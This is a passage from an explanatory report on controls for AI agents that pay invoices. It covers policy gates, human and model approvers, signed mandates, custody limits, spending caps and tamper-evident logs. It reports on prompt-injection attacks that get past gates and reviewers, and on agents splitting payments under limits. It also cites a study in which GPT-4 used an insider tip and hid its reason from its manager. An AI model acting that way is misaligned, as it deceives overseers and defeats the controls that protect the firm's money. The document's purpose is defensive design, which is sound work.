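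Jing measured how much a policy gate adds to safety when agents operate a computer. In the system tested, a planner proposes an action, the gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the log. Jing ran 313 test cases on eight versions of the system, from one with no controls to one with all of them. The cases were 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals and 32 system faults.

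| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a check of files before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

An operating-system sandbox limits which files a program can change. Much of the final gain came from the sandbox rather than the gate, but so did much of the downside. The sandbox refused six of the 54 legitimate tasks. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox had a different list of permitted locations.

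The sandbox figures come from a simulation. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five succeeded (7.6%), but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted. Jing also counted an attack as a success whenever the gate would have asked a human, as if the agent had approved its own request. A careful human reviewer would therefore lower the attack figures.

Telling models to require approval mostly failed when the prompt was the only safeguard. Jing tested three models this way, and they allowed most of the openly dangerous operations. Each model also faced 59 disguised attacks, and they let through 53, 56 and 59 of them. When the models were given the same case five times, on the setting meant to make their answers most repeatable, they gave the same answer every time in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

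The study tested computer commands rather than payments, and it excluded collusion between agents. A gate might do better with payments, because a payment has only a handful of fields, while a command can take many more forms. But no rule about those fields can show whether a supplier has changed banks. The sandbox result suggests adding a barrier that works even when the gate is wrong, such as a spending cap set at the bank.

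### A person as approver

A human approver can find out things that aren't in the firm's systems, for example by phoning the supplier about a new bank account or asking the warehouse to count again. She is also unlikely to follow an instruction hidden in an invoice, and the firm can hold her responsible for what she approves.

These advantages depend on her paying attention. Her attention can decline as requests pile up, which is called approval fatigue. She can also tend to trust a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias.

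Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. To test that, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

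Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why about 83% of testers approved the command early on. They may have trusted the agent too readily (automation bias), misunderstood the command, or not cared because the project was not theirs. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated reviewer.

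Better information helps approvers. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each on requests from an agent doing office work, including procurement. Half of the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants to send an outside auditor only the totals of some supplier invoices. A planted note leads the agent to build a file from the full invoice data, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

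| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

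Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have further reduced unsafe approvals, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase.

If the prompt for our invoice reads only "Pay supplier $48,000?", the approver has nothing to check. A better prompt would show that the payment covers 20 boxes the warehouse has not received and goes to an account that first appeared in today's email.

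Reviewers with the most basic prompt still refused 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks differed, and so did the conditions, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe. An employee who approves hundreds of correct invoices for each false one is probably more like Anthropic's testers.

People also stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions went through automatically, for example because the user had turned off approval prompts. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. These are all reports of failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often review works.

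*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. A firm should therefore be wary of relaxing its rules for an agent just because staff have approved its last 200 payments.

In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of the plan rejections may have nothing to do with safety, but the gap suggests that people engage more with a plan for a whole job than with a long series of small requests.

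### Thresholds

Because people can review only so many payments, firms usually send only some of them to a person for approval. The simplest threshold is an amount. For example, the gate pays matching invoices of up to $5,000 by itself, and a supervisor approves anything larger.

Lowering the threshold does not always make a firm safer. Suppose a supervisor would review 100 bad payments a year and stop 17% of them. If she reviewed 200 under a lower threshold, but the extra work reduced her success rate to 5%, she would stop 10 instead of 17. The two rates come from Anthropic's coding experiment and may not hold for payments, but the same can happen whenever a reviewer's success rate falls by a larger factor than the number of bad payments she reviews rises.

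A threshold based only on amount has two other weaknesses. An agent or supplier can split a bill of $45,600 into ten of $4,560, each below the limit. To prevent this, the gate can apply the limit to the total paid to a supplier over a week or a month. The amount is also a poor measure of risk. A $400 payment to a new bank account may deserve more attention than a $45,600 payment to an account the firm has used for ten years.

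The gate can therefore also escalate a payment for other reasons, such as a changed account, a first payment to a supplier or a failed match. At COSO's optical manufacturer, for example, the controller reviews any purchase priced more than 10% above the average cost. A firm can also send a supervisor a random sample of small payments, so that nobody can count on an amount being too small for review. Our invoice would reach the supervisor anyway, because of both its size and the email about the account.

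### A second model as approver

A second model can read an email, which fixed rules cannot, and it does not get tired as a human supervisor does. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its success rate did not change with the length of the session. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. This result is the best argument for using a model as the approver, although it comes from the reviewer's own developer and concerns coding.

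The design of the reviewer matters as much as the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions.

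A reviewer who cannot see the agent's reasons also cannot tell where a detail came from. If the user never named an item, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. This would be a serious gap for payments, because the reviewer would see an account number without knowing whether the agent took it from the supplier file, took it from an email or made it up. A reviewer of payments should therefore get the order, the delivery count and the account on file directly from the firm's systems, but still not see the agent's reasons.

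Anthropic's engineers also examined the dangerous actions that the reviewer had let through. In most of them, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as authorization for the action. A model that approves invoices could similarly confuse a standing permission with approval of one payment, for example by taking last month's approval of a supplier as approval of this month's bill.

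Anthropic does not consider its reviewer a substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. A firm can likewise let the second model stop or escalate a payment, but never overrule the gate or replace the supervisor. A wrong objection from the model would then cause some delay, while the firm's other checks would still protect it if the model wrongly accepted a payment, perhaps because it made the same mistake as the agent that proposed it.

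### An approval that covers one payment

No matter who approves a payment, the firm must make sure that the payment it sends is the one they approved. Otherwise an agent could get approval to send $45,600 to the supplier's usual account, then change the account number and pay somebody else. Software can prevent this with a hash, a short code calculated from a record's contents. Changing a single digit in the record produces a different code.

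For our invoice, the procedure could work like this:

1. The maker submits a proposal with fixed fields: the supplier, account number, amount, currency, invoice number and a hash of the invoice file.
2. The gate fetches the order, the delivery count and the account on file, and runs the match. It refuses $48,000, so the maker submits $45,600.
3. The supervisor sees the fields themselves, rather than the maker's summary of them, and approves.
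4. The gate issues an approval with a unique number, the supervisor's name, an expiry time and a hash of the whole proposal.
5. Just before paying, the payment software recalculates the hash from the payment it is about to send. If anything has changed since the approval, the two hashes differ and it refuses.
6. The payment software checks that the approval has not expired, that nobody has used it and that the firm still owes the money.
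7. It marks the approval as used and then sends the payment.

In the last step, the software marks the approval as used before it sends the payment. If it sent the payment first and then failed, the approval would still look unused and the firm could pay twice. If the connection fails after the approval is marked, the payment may not have gone out, so someone has to ask the bank before issuing a new approval.

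Jing gained both protections, the recheck and the single use, after tests showed they were needed. The system's first version compared only a hash of the stated intention, so an attacker could get approval for one file and swap in another. Rechecking the file itself before execution raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another version let an approval work more than once and blocked only 77.8% of reuse attempts. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%.

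Tests that ran the system exposed these flaws and two others, none of which Jing found when reviewing the design. One of the others was in the log, where 9.66% of the records disappeared when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. Making the programs take turns fixed it. In a payment system, losing the record of an approval's use could make the approval look unused.

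This kind of approval guarantees that the firm pays exactly what the supervisor approved, but if the email about the new account has fooled her, the firm will still pay the wrong account.

### Signed proof of what the customer wanted

When an agent shops on someone's behalf, the seller and the card company need evidence that the customer agreed to the purchase, and the firm's internal approval is of little use to them. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence as mandates, which are signed digital records of what a customer has authorized. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can verify with a matching public key. Any change to the record makes the signature invalid.

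Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026, it announced that it was donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). FIDO Alliance working groups are now writing specifications based on AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what the consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

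AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two mandates. The Checkout Mandate goes to the seller and covers what the customer is buying. The Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and covers the payment for that purchase. In UCP, a commerce protocol that can use AP2, the Checkout Mandate is meant to protect the seller and the Payment Mandate is meant to protect the funds.

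Suppose an employee wants a shopping agent to buy 400 boxes online for up to $48,000 while she is in meetings. The steps are as follows:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which set limits instead of naming a final purchase. They list the permitted sellers, the items and quantities, and the budget.
2. A "trusted surface" shows her these limits. This is a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved. She confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates with her key. They include the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
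3. The agent fills a cart. The seller signs the final checkout, which lists the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this one purchase with its own key. Both contain a hash of the seller's signed checkout, which ties the payment to this cart.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet company, verifies the Payment Mandates and issues a token that can pay for the purchase.
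6. The seller verifies that the cart is within the employee's limits, and its payment processor verifies that the payment belongs to the cart. Both return signed receipts.

A user who is available can see the final cart and approve the closed mandates directly. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a seller can also require this when it cannot tell whether a purchase meets the user's limits.

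AP2 requires every party to verify mandates with fixed code, even if that party uses a language model for other work. Each verifier therefore acts as a small payment gate. The hash ties a mandate to one cart, so the mandate cannot be used to pay for another, much as the supervisor's approval of our invoice cannot be used to pay a different account. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what each party saw.

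A valid signature proves that someone with the right key signed these exact terms, but not that the customer wanted them. The agent drafts the mandates, and the specification does not define how the agent should determine what the customer wants. If the employee asked for small boxes and the agent entered the product code for large ones, she might sign without noticing, like the reviewers who approved unsafe requests in the experiments.

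AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign in place of the customer, if the verifiers trust that company. The signature then proves only that the company vouches for the customer's consent.

The protocol also defines separate roles but doesn't require different parties to fill them. The specification allows a single entity to play every role, so one company may provide the shopping agent, the trusted surface and the payment credentials. A firm that relies on AP2 for segregation of duties would have to find out who runs each part.

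Another weakness is that an agent might try to use the same open mandate twice, since open mandates set limits rather than name one purchase. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. This rule relies on the agent to police itself, even though the specification elsewhere treats agents as potential attackers. Jing's system records the use of an approval in the executor, which the agent doesn't control. A credential provider could similarly keep its own list of used mandates.

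Finally, a mandate describes a purchase before delivery. If the seller ships 380 boxes, the employee's signature on an order for 400 is still valid and covers $48,000. The signature also doesn't show that her employer allowed her to spend that much. The firm still needs to approve the purchase itself beforehand and compare the order with the delivery record afterwards.

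## Custody: keeping the means of payment away from the model

Once the supervisor has approved $45,600 for the 380 boxes, a person or program has to make the bank send the money. Whoever can do that has custody. In software, that includes any party that can make a bank, a card network or a blockchain act, even if it never sees the password or key. (A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain, on which people can send digital money without a bank.)

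An agent has direct custody if the bank password is in its prompt or in a file it can read. The agent can also leak the password, and an attacker who obtains it through prompt injection can keep making payments from another computer after the firm shuts the agent down.

The agent can instead send its requests to a payment service that keeps the password. Nobody can then steal the password from the agent, but the agent can still trigger any payment the service will carry out.

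Permission to edit the list of approved payees is a form of custody, because whoever has it can redirect payments. Suppose one agent maintains the supplier file but cannot pay anyone. It believes the fraudulent email about the new bank account and replaces the box supplier's account number. The next day another agent prepares the invoice. The payment gate finds that the account matches the one on file, the supervisor approves $45,600, and the treasurer sends it to the wrong account. Tying the approval to the account number doesn't help, because the number changed before anyone approved the payment.

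An agent that edits the payee file decides where the money goes, even if others control when it is sent. Permission to edit payees is therefore a custody power in practice, and a firm should keep it away from agents that prepare, approve or send payments. The same applies to permission to raise a spending limit.

### A service that holds the key

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service of this kind, which left its trial phase in August 2026, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Agents use it to buy data, articles and access to other software. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* explains that many of these purchases cost less than $1 and that card fees would make them uneconomic. The agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar.

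AgentCore supports x402, a protocol started by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and named after the web's "402 Payment Required" message. A purchase works like this:

1. The agent asks a seller's server for some data. The server replies with a 402 message that states the price and the address to pay.
2. The agent's software passes this payment request to AgentCore.
3. AgentCore checks the price against the budget and expiry time of the agent's current session.
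4. If the payment fits, AgentCore uses a key that the agent cannot read to sign it, and returns the signed payment.
5. The agent's software sends the signed payment to the seller. The seller, or a company acting for it called a facilitator, submits it to the blockchain.

The facilitator never holds the money. It verifies and submits a payment that the buyer has already signed, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation.

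AWS also divides access to the service among four roles, described in *IAM roles for AgentCore payments*. An administrator connects the service to a wallet provider. A management role creates wallets and sessions and sets the sessions' budgets, but is explicitly barred from making payments. A payment role can pay within a session but cannot create one. A service role, which no human user has, fetches the credentials. AWS warns customers never to let one role both create sessions and pay, because that role could get around its budget by opening a new session with a larger budget.

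This is segregation of duties in the accounting sense, but it covers only the spending limit, not individual payments. The payee and the price come from the seller's request, and AWS's *Process a payment* shows that the software for one popular agent framework pays such requests automatically unless the developer turns this off. The only limit listed in AWS's *SessionLimits* is a maximum total. The wallet company Privy, whose wallets work with the service, notes that there are "no per-recipient allowlists". An agent with a $50 session could therefore send all $50 to one dishonest website.

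AgentCore keeps the key and the power to set the budget away from the agent, but the agent can still both decide to make a particular payment and make it. A firm can separate these two powers by turning off automatic payment and having a person or another program decide whether to pay. It can also put a rule-based filter in front of the paid tools, as AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* recommends, to control which agents may call them and with what details.

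The x402 protocol's specification leaves budget management on the buyer's side out of scope, so a buyer who uses the protocol without a service like AgentCore has to build these limits or do without them.

### Keys with their own budgets

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), written by the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, also starts with a 402 message and works with several payment methods. Mao and colleagues judged it the most operationally mature of the agent payment protocols they surveyed in early 2026.

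On Tempo's blockchain, a wallet's owner can authorize an access key, an extra signing key with its own restrictions. An example in MPP's *Managing agent spend* limits the key to seven days, $10 a day in one stablecoin, and one recipient. An agent using this key could lose at most about $70, all of it to a recipient the owner chose.

| | AgentCore payments | MPP with an access key on Tempo |
|---|---|---|
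| Who sets the limits | A management role that cannot pay | The owner of the wallet |
| What signs the payment | AWS's service, with a key the agent cannot read | Wallet software connected to the agent, with the restricted key |
| Available limits | Total amount and expiry for each session | Amount per period, recipients, permitted functions and expiry |
| Who decides on a particular payment | The agent, by default | The agent, by default |

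MPP's recipient restriction is useful to a firm that pays the same suppliers repeatedly, because it stops the agent from sending money to anyone else. AgentCore has the advantage of keeping the key off the agent's computer, so an attacker who takes over that computer won't find it there.

Both advantages depend on the setup. MPP's simplest example reads an ordinary private key, which has none of an access key's restrictions, from the settings of the server that runs the payment software. The protocol's software kit also has a "maxAmount" setting that a developer could easily mistake for a budget, but it caps each charge and leaves the total unlimited. MPP's guidance is to use an access key's limit to cap total spending.

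### Tokens and cards for one purchase

Firms can also give an agent a means of payment that works for only one purchase. Stripe's shared payment tokens let a seller charge a stored card without seeing its number. A sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* names one seller, allows a charge of up to $10 and expires after 24 hours, so a thief who stole it from the seller would gain little.

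The token offers less protection against the agent because the agent's side creates it. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum amount to match the purchase and can revoke the token. To keep the duties separate, a program the agent doesn't control should create the token and copy the seller and the amount into it from the supervisor's approval.

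Virtual cards are card numbers without a physical card, and a firm can create one for each task. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards that stop working after one purchase. The firm can limit a card to certain kinds of business, such as airlines and hotels, and can have its own program approve or decline every charge. By default, the program has two seconds to respond before the card's own rules apply instead. No supervisor can compare an invoice with a delivery record in two seconds, so a person has to approve the purchase before the agent gets the card. The card's rules should also be strict enough to be safe on their own, in case the program doesn't respond.

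Stripe can also let agents create cards and cardholders. An agent with this permission can get around the limit on a single-use card by creating another card.

A card issuer checks a token's seller, amount and expiry before money moves, but *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blockchain checks only what the buyer's wallet signed. If the buyer told the agent to pay by Friday but the signed message doesn't include that deadline, the blockchain won't enforce it.

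*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, a companion paper by You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), shows how easily a limit can get lost. A buyer tells a shopping agent to pay a coffee seller at most $25 by Friday. The wallet signs a common kind of message called a permit, which shows the right seller, amount and date. But Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit. Once it is submitted, the seller can spend the $25 at any time and send it to any address. A thief who steals the seller's key a month later could take the money.

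The paper compares what the buyer allowed with everything that a signed message makes possible. The buyer's mandate allows a series of transfers v₁, v₂, ..., vₙ if:

- every transfer goes to a permitted payee, in the permitted currency and on the permitted blockchain
- every transfer happens within the permitted time
- v₁ + v₂ + ... + vₙ is no more than the cap

A signed message respects the mandate only if every series of transfers anyone could cause with it meets the mandate's conditions. The message therefore has to fix the recipient, the total amount and the time of the transfer itself.

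You et al. generated 2,130 signed messages and attacked them on local copies of the payment software. Of these, 1,680 made a forbidden transfer possible. Simulating the intended payment, which many wallets do before signing, missed 840 of the 1,680. Checking the displayed details and expiry, combined with a list of approved addresses, missed 265. The researchers' own checker caught all 1,680 and accepted the remaining 450 messages. The researchers wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, so the checker may do worse against attacks they didn't think of. They also chose which kinds of faulty message to generate, so the figures don't measure how common such faults are in real payments. But the results show that a list of approved addresses is not enough if an approved party can pass the money on.

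### Ten payments of $4,800

Suppose the payment service refuses any payment above $5,000. An agent with a $48,000 invoice could split it into ten payments of $4,800, one for every 40 boxes. The service would accept each payment, and the full $48,000 would leave the bank, including the $2,400 for boxes that never arrived.

A daily cap of $10,000 stops this. The service pays an amount a only if both conditions hold:

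a ≤ $5,000 and S + a ≤ $10,000

where S is the total it has already paid that day. After two payments, S is $9,600. The third would bring it to $14,400, so the service refuses it.

The cap slows the loss but doesn't stop it. If nobody notices, the agent can make two payments a day and send the whole $48,000 in five days. A firm can therefore lose at most roughly the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody stops the agent. A weekly or monthly cap limits the loss over a longer period. An agent may also be able to spend two days' caps within minutes. Stripe's daily limits reset at midnight UTC, according to its *Issuing spending controls*, so under a rule like ours an agent could make two payments just before midnight and two just after, for a total of $19,200.

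Payments can also get past a limit within a single day because running totals can update late. Stripe says its totals can lag by up to 30 seconds. If the agent submits all ten payments in that time, the total may still be zero when the third one arrives. A service can prevent this by subtracting each payment from the budget before signing and adding the amount back if signing fails, as AgentCore does. Stripe also warns that a tip or fee added after a purchase can push spending over a limit.

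Employees split purchases too. A clerk who may order up to $5,000 without a signature can split one large order into several small ones. He usually does this to avoid his manager, and it is fairly easy to recognize because the orders go to one supplier, close together and just under the limit. He also has to write each order, and a colleague may ask why.

An agent may split a payment without intending to evade oversight. If its payment tool returns the error "maximum $5,000", dividing the bill is an obvious way to finish the task, and ten payments are hardly more work for software than one. AWS notes that a model might also repeat a payment after an unexpected retry. A rule against deliberate splitting works reasonably well as a warning to staff, but it is a poor control for agents because it depends on intent. A cap on the total works whatever the reason for the small payments.

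The cap has to cover everything that draws on the same money. Ten agents with a $10,000 daily cap each can spend $100,000 a day between them. At Stripe, a cardholder's limit applies across all of that cardholder's cards, so an agent can't exceed it by creating new cards, but it can if it is also able to create new cardholders.

### Several signatures, delays and a stop switch

Some accounts require signatures from several keys before a payment can go out. If an account has n keys and requires k signatures, a thief needs k keys, and the firm can lose n − k keys and still pay its bills. For our invoice, the firm could give one key each to the payment service, the supervisor and the treasurer, and require signatures from any two. An attacker who took over the payment service could then prepare the payment but not complete it.

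This fails if the two keys are kept in the same place, such as one server, because a single break-in exposes both. It also fails if the supervisor signs whatever appears on her screen, which is the problem of inattentive approval again.

Before an agent can spend from a Privy wallet through AgentCore, the wallet's owner must approve the agent's key as a signer. From then on the service can sign payments without the owner, so adding a signer does not mean that each payment needs another signature. In the terms Chen and colleagues use for coding agents, adding a signer replicates the owner's authority rather than separating it. The owner can still revoke the agent's access or withdraw the money at any time.

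A delay between approval and payment gives people time to find a mistake. The firm could hold every payment to a new or changed account for two days and send a notice to the supplier's contact address already on file. If the supplier replies that it never changed its account, the firm cancels the payment. The delay is useless if nobody looks at the held payments or if the agent can shorten it.

Card payments usually settle a day or two after the purchase, but on a blockchain someone has to add that delay. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol can do this by holding a buyer's money in escrow and releasing it to the seller later, but it accounted for only 0.5% of the 26,653 payments that You and colleagues sampled on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network.

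Finally, a firm needs a way to stop payments at once that the agent can't reverse. It's better to freeze the card, revoke the key or close the session at the service that holds the money than to rely on a stop button inside the agent's software, because whatever has gone wrong with the agent may affect the button too.

Firms sometimes want an agent to act on a card itself. Stripe, for example, suggests that a monitoring agent could freeze a card after a suspicious purchase. In Stripe's examples, the requests to freeze a card and to change its limit go to the same address and use the same secret key. An agent with that key could therefore also unfreeze the card or raise its limit. It would be safer to give the agent a tool that can only freeze cards, and to leave unfreezing to a person.

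Stopping the agent doesn't cancel payments it has already signed. Under x402, a seller can submit a signed payment until it expires. Privy puts that window at about 60 seconds, which is short enough to do little harm. The coffee buyer's permit is an example of the risk when no expiry covers the transfer itself.

### Whether the agent has custody anyway

These arrangements hide the key, but they don't take custody away if the payment service signs whatever the agent requests. An attacker who controls the agent then doesn't need the key, because the agent can get any request executed, which counts as custody under the definition at the start of this section.

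Custody is a matter of degree. An agent with the bank password can empty the account, while one with MPP's sample access key can send only about $70 to one known recipient. A firm can absorb the loss if it wrongly trusts the second agent. Keeping the full key away from the agent matters because whoever has it can ignore any limit that the firm's own software applies.

An agent can need almost no custody if it receives only a signed payment for a fixed amount to a fixed payee. In You and colleagues' sample from Base, 98.7% of the payments were of a kind that anyone holding the signature could have submitted, but the money could have gone only to the payee named in the signature. A thief could choose only when the payment happened, within its time window.

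A cap limits how much a firm can lose, but a payment within the cap can still be wrong. Firms also tend to raise caps as the work grows. The $45,600 payment for the boxes exceeds both the $5,000 limit and the $10,000 cap. If the firm raised both to $50,000 to allow it, the agent would have the same freedom with every other payment. The firm would do better to keep the standing limits low and let the supervisor's approval unlock only this payment, to this account, for this amount. The agent could then fail to send the $45,600, but it could not send it to any other account.

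### Payments that nobody can reverse

A firm that pays by card and later finds a mistake may get its money back. Stripe allows disputes to be submitted up to 110 days after a charge clears, and one of its examples of an overcharge is a supplier who ships part of an order and charges for all of it. A firm that had paid $48,000 for our 380 boxes by card could dispute $2,400, though it might lose.

A buyer who pays in stablecoin has no card issuer to appeal to. Stripe's *Machine payments* explains that sellers can refund machine payments through Stripe, but that helps only if the money went to an honest seller and not a thief.

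A later check is worth less when payments can't be reversed. Suppose a daily reconciliation finds 90% of wrong payments, and the firm recovers 80% of the money it asks for. The check saves 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of what the firm would otherwise lose on wrong payments. If nobody can reverse the payments, the check saves nothing on the ones it finds and can only stop later ones. A payment gate that catches half of the wrong payments in advance would then save more on those payments than a reconciliation that found all of them.

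When payments are irreversible, a firm should put more of its effort into checks before signing. Delaying payments also helps, because a review that would otherwise happen after the money left can happen before. If the firm holds payments for two days and reviews them daily, it can stop any bad payment the reviewer catches.

Checking every very small purchase would cost more than it could save, so the firm can limit the amount at stake instead. Businesses have long done this with petty cash: they give a clerk $200 in a tin for stamps and taxis and don't approve each purchase. An agent's wallet can work the same way. If it contains $200, and the agent can neither refill it nor borrow, the agent can't lose more than $200 through a hallucination, an attack or a faulty limit. The $45,600 for the boxes should stay in a bank account that the agent cannot reach.

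## Record-keeping and reconciliation: who writes the books and who checks them

After the firm pays $45,600 for the 380 boxes, somebody must enter the payment in the books, and somebody else must check that entry against evidence from outside the books. An agent could do either job, but whether the firm can trust its work depends largely on which records the agent can write to.

### Four records of one payment

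| Record | Who writes it | What it contains for the boxes | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The model | "I confirmed the delivery and paid $45,600" | The model can state anything |
| The tool log | The software that carries out the agent's requests | The time, amount and account number of the request, and the bank's reply | The software has a fault, or the agent can edit the log |
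| The ledger | Whoever posts entries, possibly the agent | $45,600 less cash, and $45,600 less owed to the supplier | Someone posts a false entry, posts one twice or leaves one out |
| The bank's record | The bank | $45,600 paid to a particular account on a particular day | The bank makes a mistake, which is rare |

The tool log and the ledger are easy to confuse because software may write both. The log records events, such as a request to pay, while the ledger records what those events mean for the business, for example that the payment settled a debt for stock. The ledger can therefore be wrong even when the log is perfect.

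What an agent requests can also differ from what happens. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that trade securities, gives an invented example. An agent orders 2,000 shares and later 1,000 more, so its book shows 3,000. The broker fills only 800 of the second order, so the broker's statement shows 2,800. Nobody has been dishonest, but the agent will base its next decision on the wrong number.

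In their survey, Ren and colleagues rank evidence about agents as an auditor would. Confirmation from an outside party, such as a broker, ranks highest, followed by internal records such as tool logs. The agent's own reasoning ranks lowest, and they class it as "management representation", the auditors' term for what a company's managers tell them.

There are good reasons to put the agent's own account last. In one experiment the survey covers, GPT-4 played a trader who received an insider tip. It used the tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. An agent can also give a wrong explanation without hiding anything. In another study, models classified financial data, and the inputs they said had mattered did not match those that had driven their answers.

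If an ordinary program's decision is poorly explained, an auditor can rerun the program on the same inputs. This works less well with agents. The survey cites a study that reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models were only 50% to 96% repeatable, while some smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. If an auditor reran our agent on the invoice for the boxes and got a different answer, she couldn't tell whether someone had changed the model or the inputs, or whether the model's output had varied on its own. The firm therefore needs to save the inputs and the model's version at the time of the decision.

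### Evidence the agent cannot write

Comparing an agent's ledger entries with another document tests the agent only if a wrong entry would probably fail the comparison. Suppose 2% of the entries are wrong and the agent also writes the document that the reconciler compares them with. A wrong entry can then pass as easily as a right one, in which case 2% of the entries that pass are still wrong.

Now suppose the reconciler uses the bank's record instead. Correct entries always match it, and wrong ones match by accident 5% of the time. The share of wrong entries among those that pass is then

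(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. The percentages are invented, but the reason for the improvement is general: the agent can't adjust the bank's record to fit its own entry.

The agent must not be able to alter the evidence before it reaches the reconciler. Rita Crundwell collected the mail in Dixon, which gave her the opportunity to tamper with bank statements before anyone else saw them. An agent that downloads the statement and passes it to the reconciler has the same opportunity. The reconciler should have its own read-only login at the bank and should ask the bank for a list of all the firm's accounts and cards. Otherwise the reconciliation could miss a card that the agent created and left out of the books, just as Crundwell's secret account was missed.

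The agent's own records are still useful for catching accidental errors. Software can detect that an entry's debits and credits differ, or that two entries have the same invoice number. But it can't determine from those entries alone whether the money left the account.

The bank's record is independent but covers only the payment, so it doesn't show that 20 boxes are missing. It would also match the ledger if a thief received the $45,600 through the fraudulent change of account. To find that loss, the reconciler needs the supplier's statement, which would show the bill as unpaid.

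### Append-only logs and hash chains

Even a log that the agent doesn't write is of little use if the agent can edit it. Ren and colleagues treat any record that an agent can rewrite, however detailed, as the agent's own account.

An append-only log accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Accountants correct a ledger in much the same way, leaving the wrong entry in place and posting a second one that reverses it, so a reader can see both. Under US rules, securities brokers can either keep electronic records in storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate any changed or deleted record. As the survey points out, these rules govern a broker's books and do not settle whether the broker must keep an agent's prompts and memory.

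A hash chain makes changes detectable even where the storage doesn't prevent them. It uses the same kind of hash as the approval procedure for the boxes, except that each hash also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash calculation, ‖ means "joined to", and h₀ is a fixed starting value. For our payment, the chain works like this:

1. The payment software writes r₁, the supervisor's approval of $45,600, and calculates h₁ from h₀ and r₁.
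2. It writes r₂, the request to the bank, and calculates h₂ from h₁ and r₂.
3. It writes r₃, the bank's reply, and calculates h₃ from h₂ and r₃.
4. It sends h₃ to an auditor, who stores it where neither the agent nor the payment software can change it.
5. To check the log later, the auditor recalculates the hashes from the beginning and compares the last one with the stored copy.

If someone changes the approval in r₁ to $48,000, h₁ changes, which changes h₂, which changes h₃. The new h₃ no longer matches the auditor's copy.

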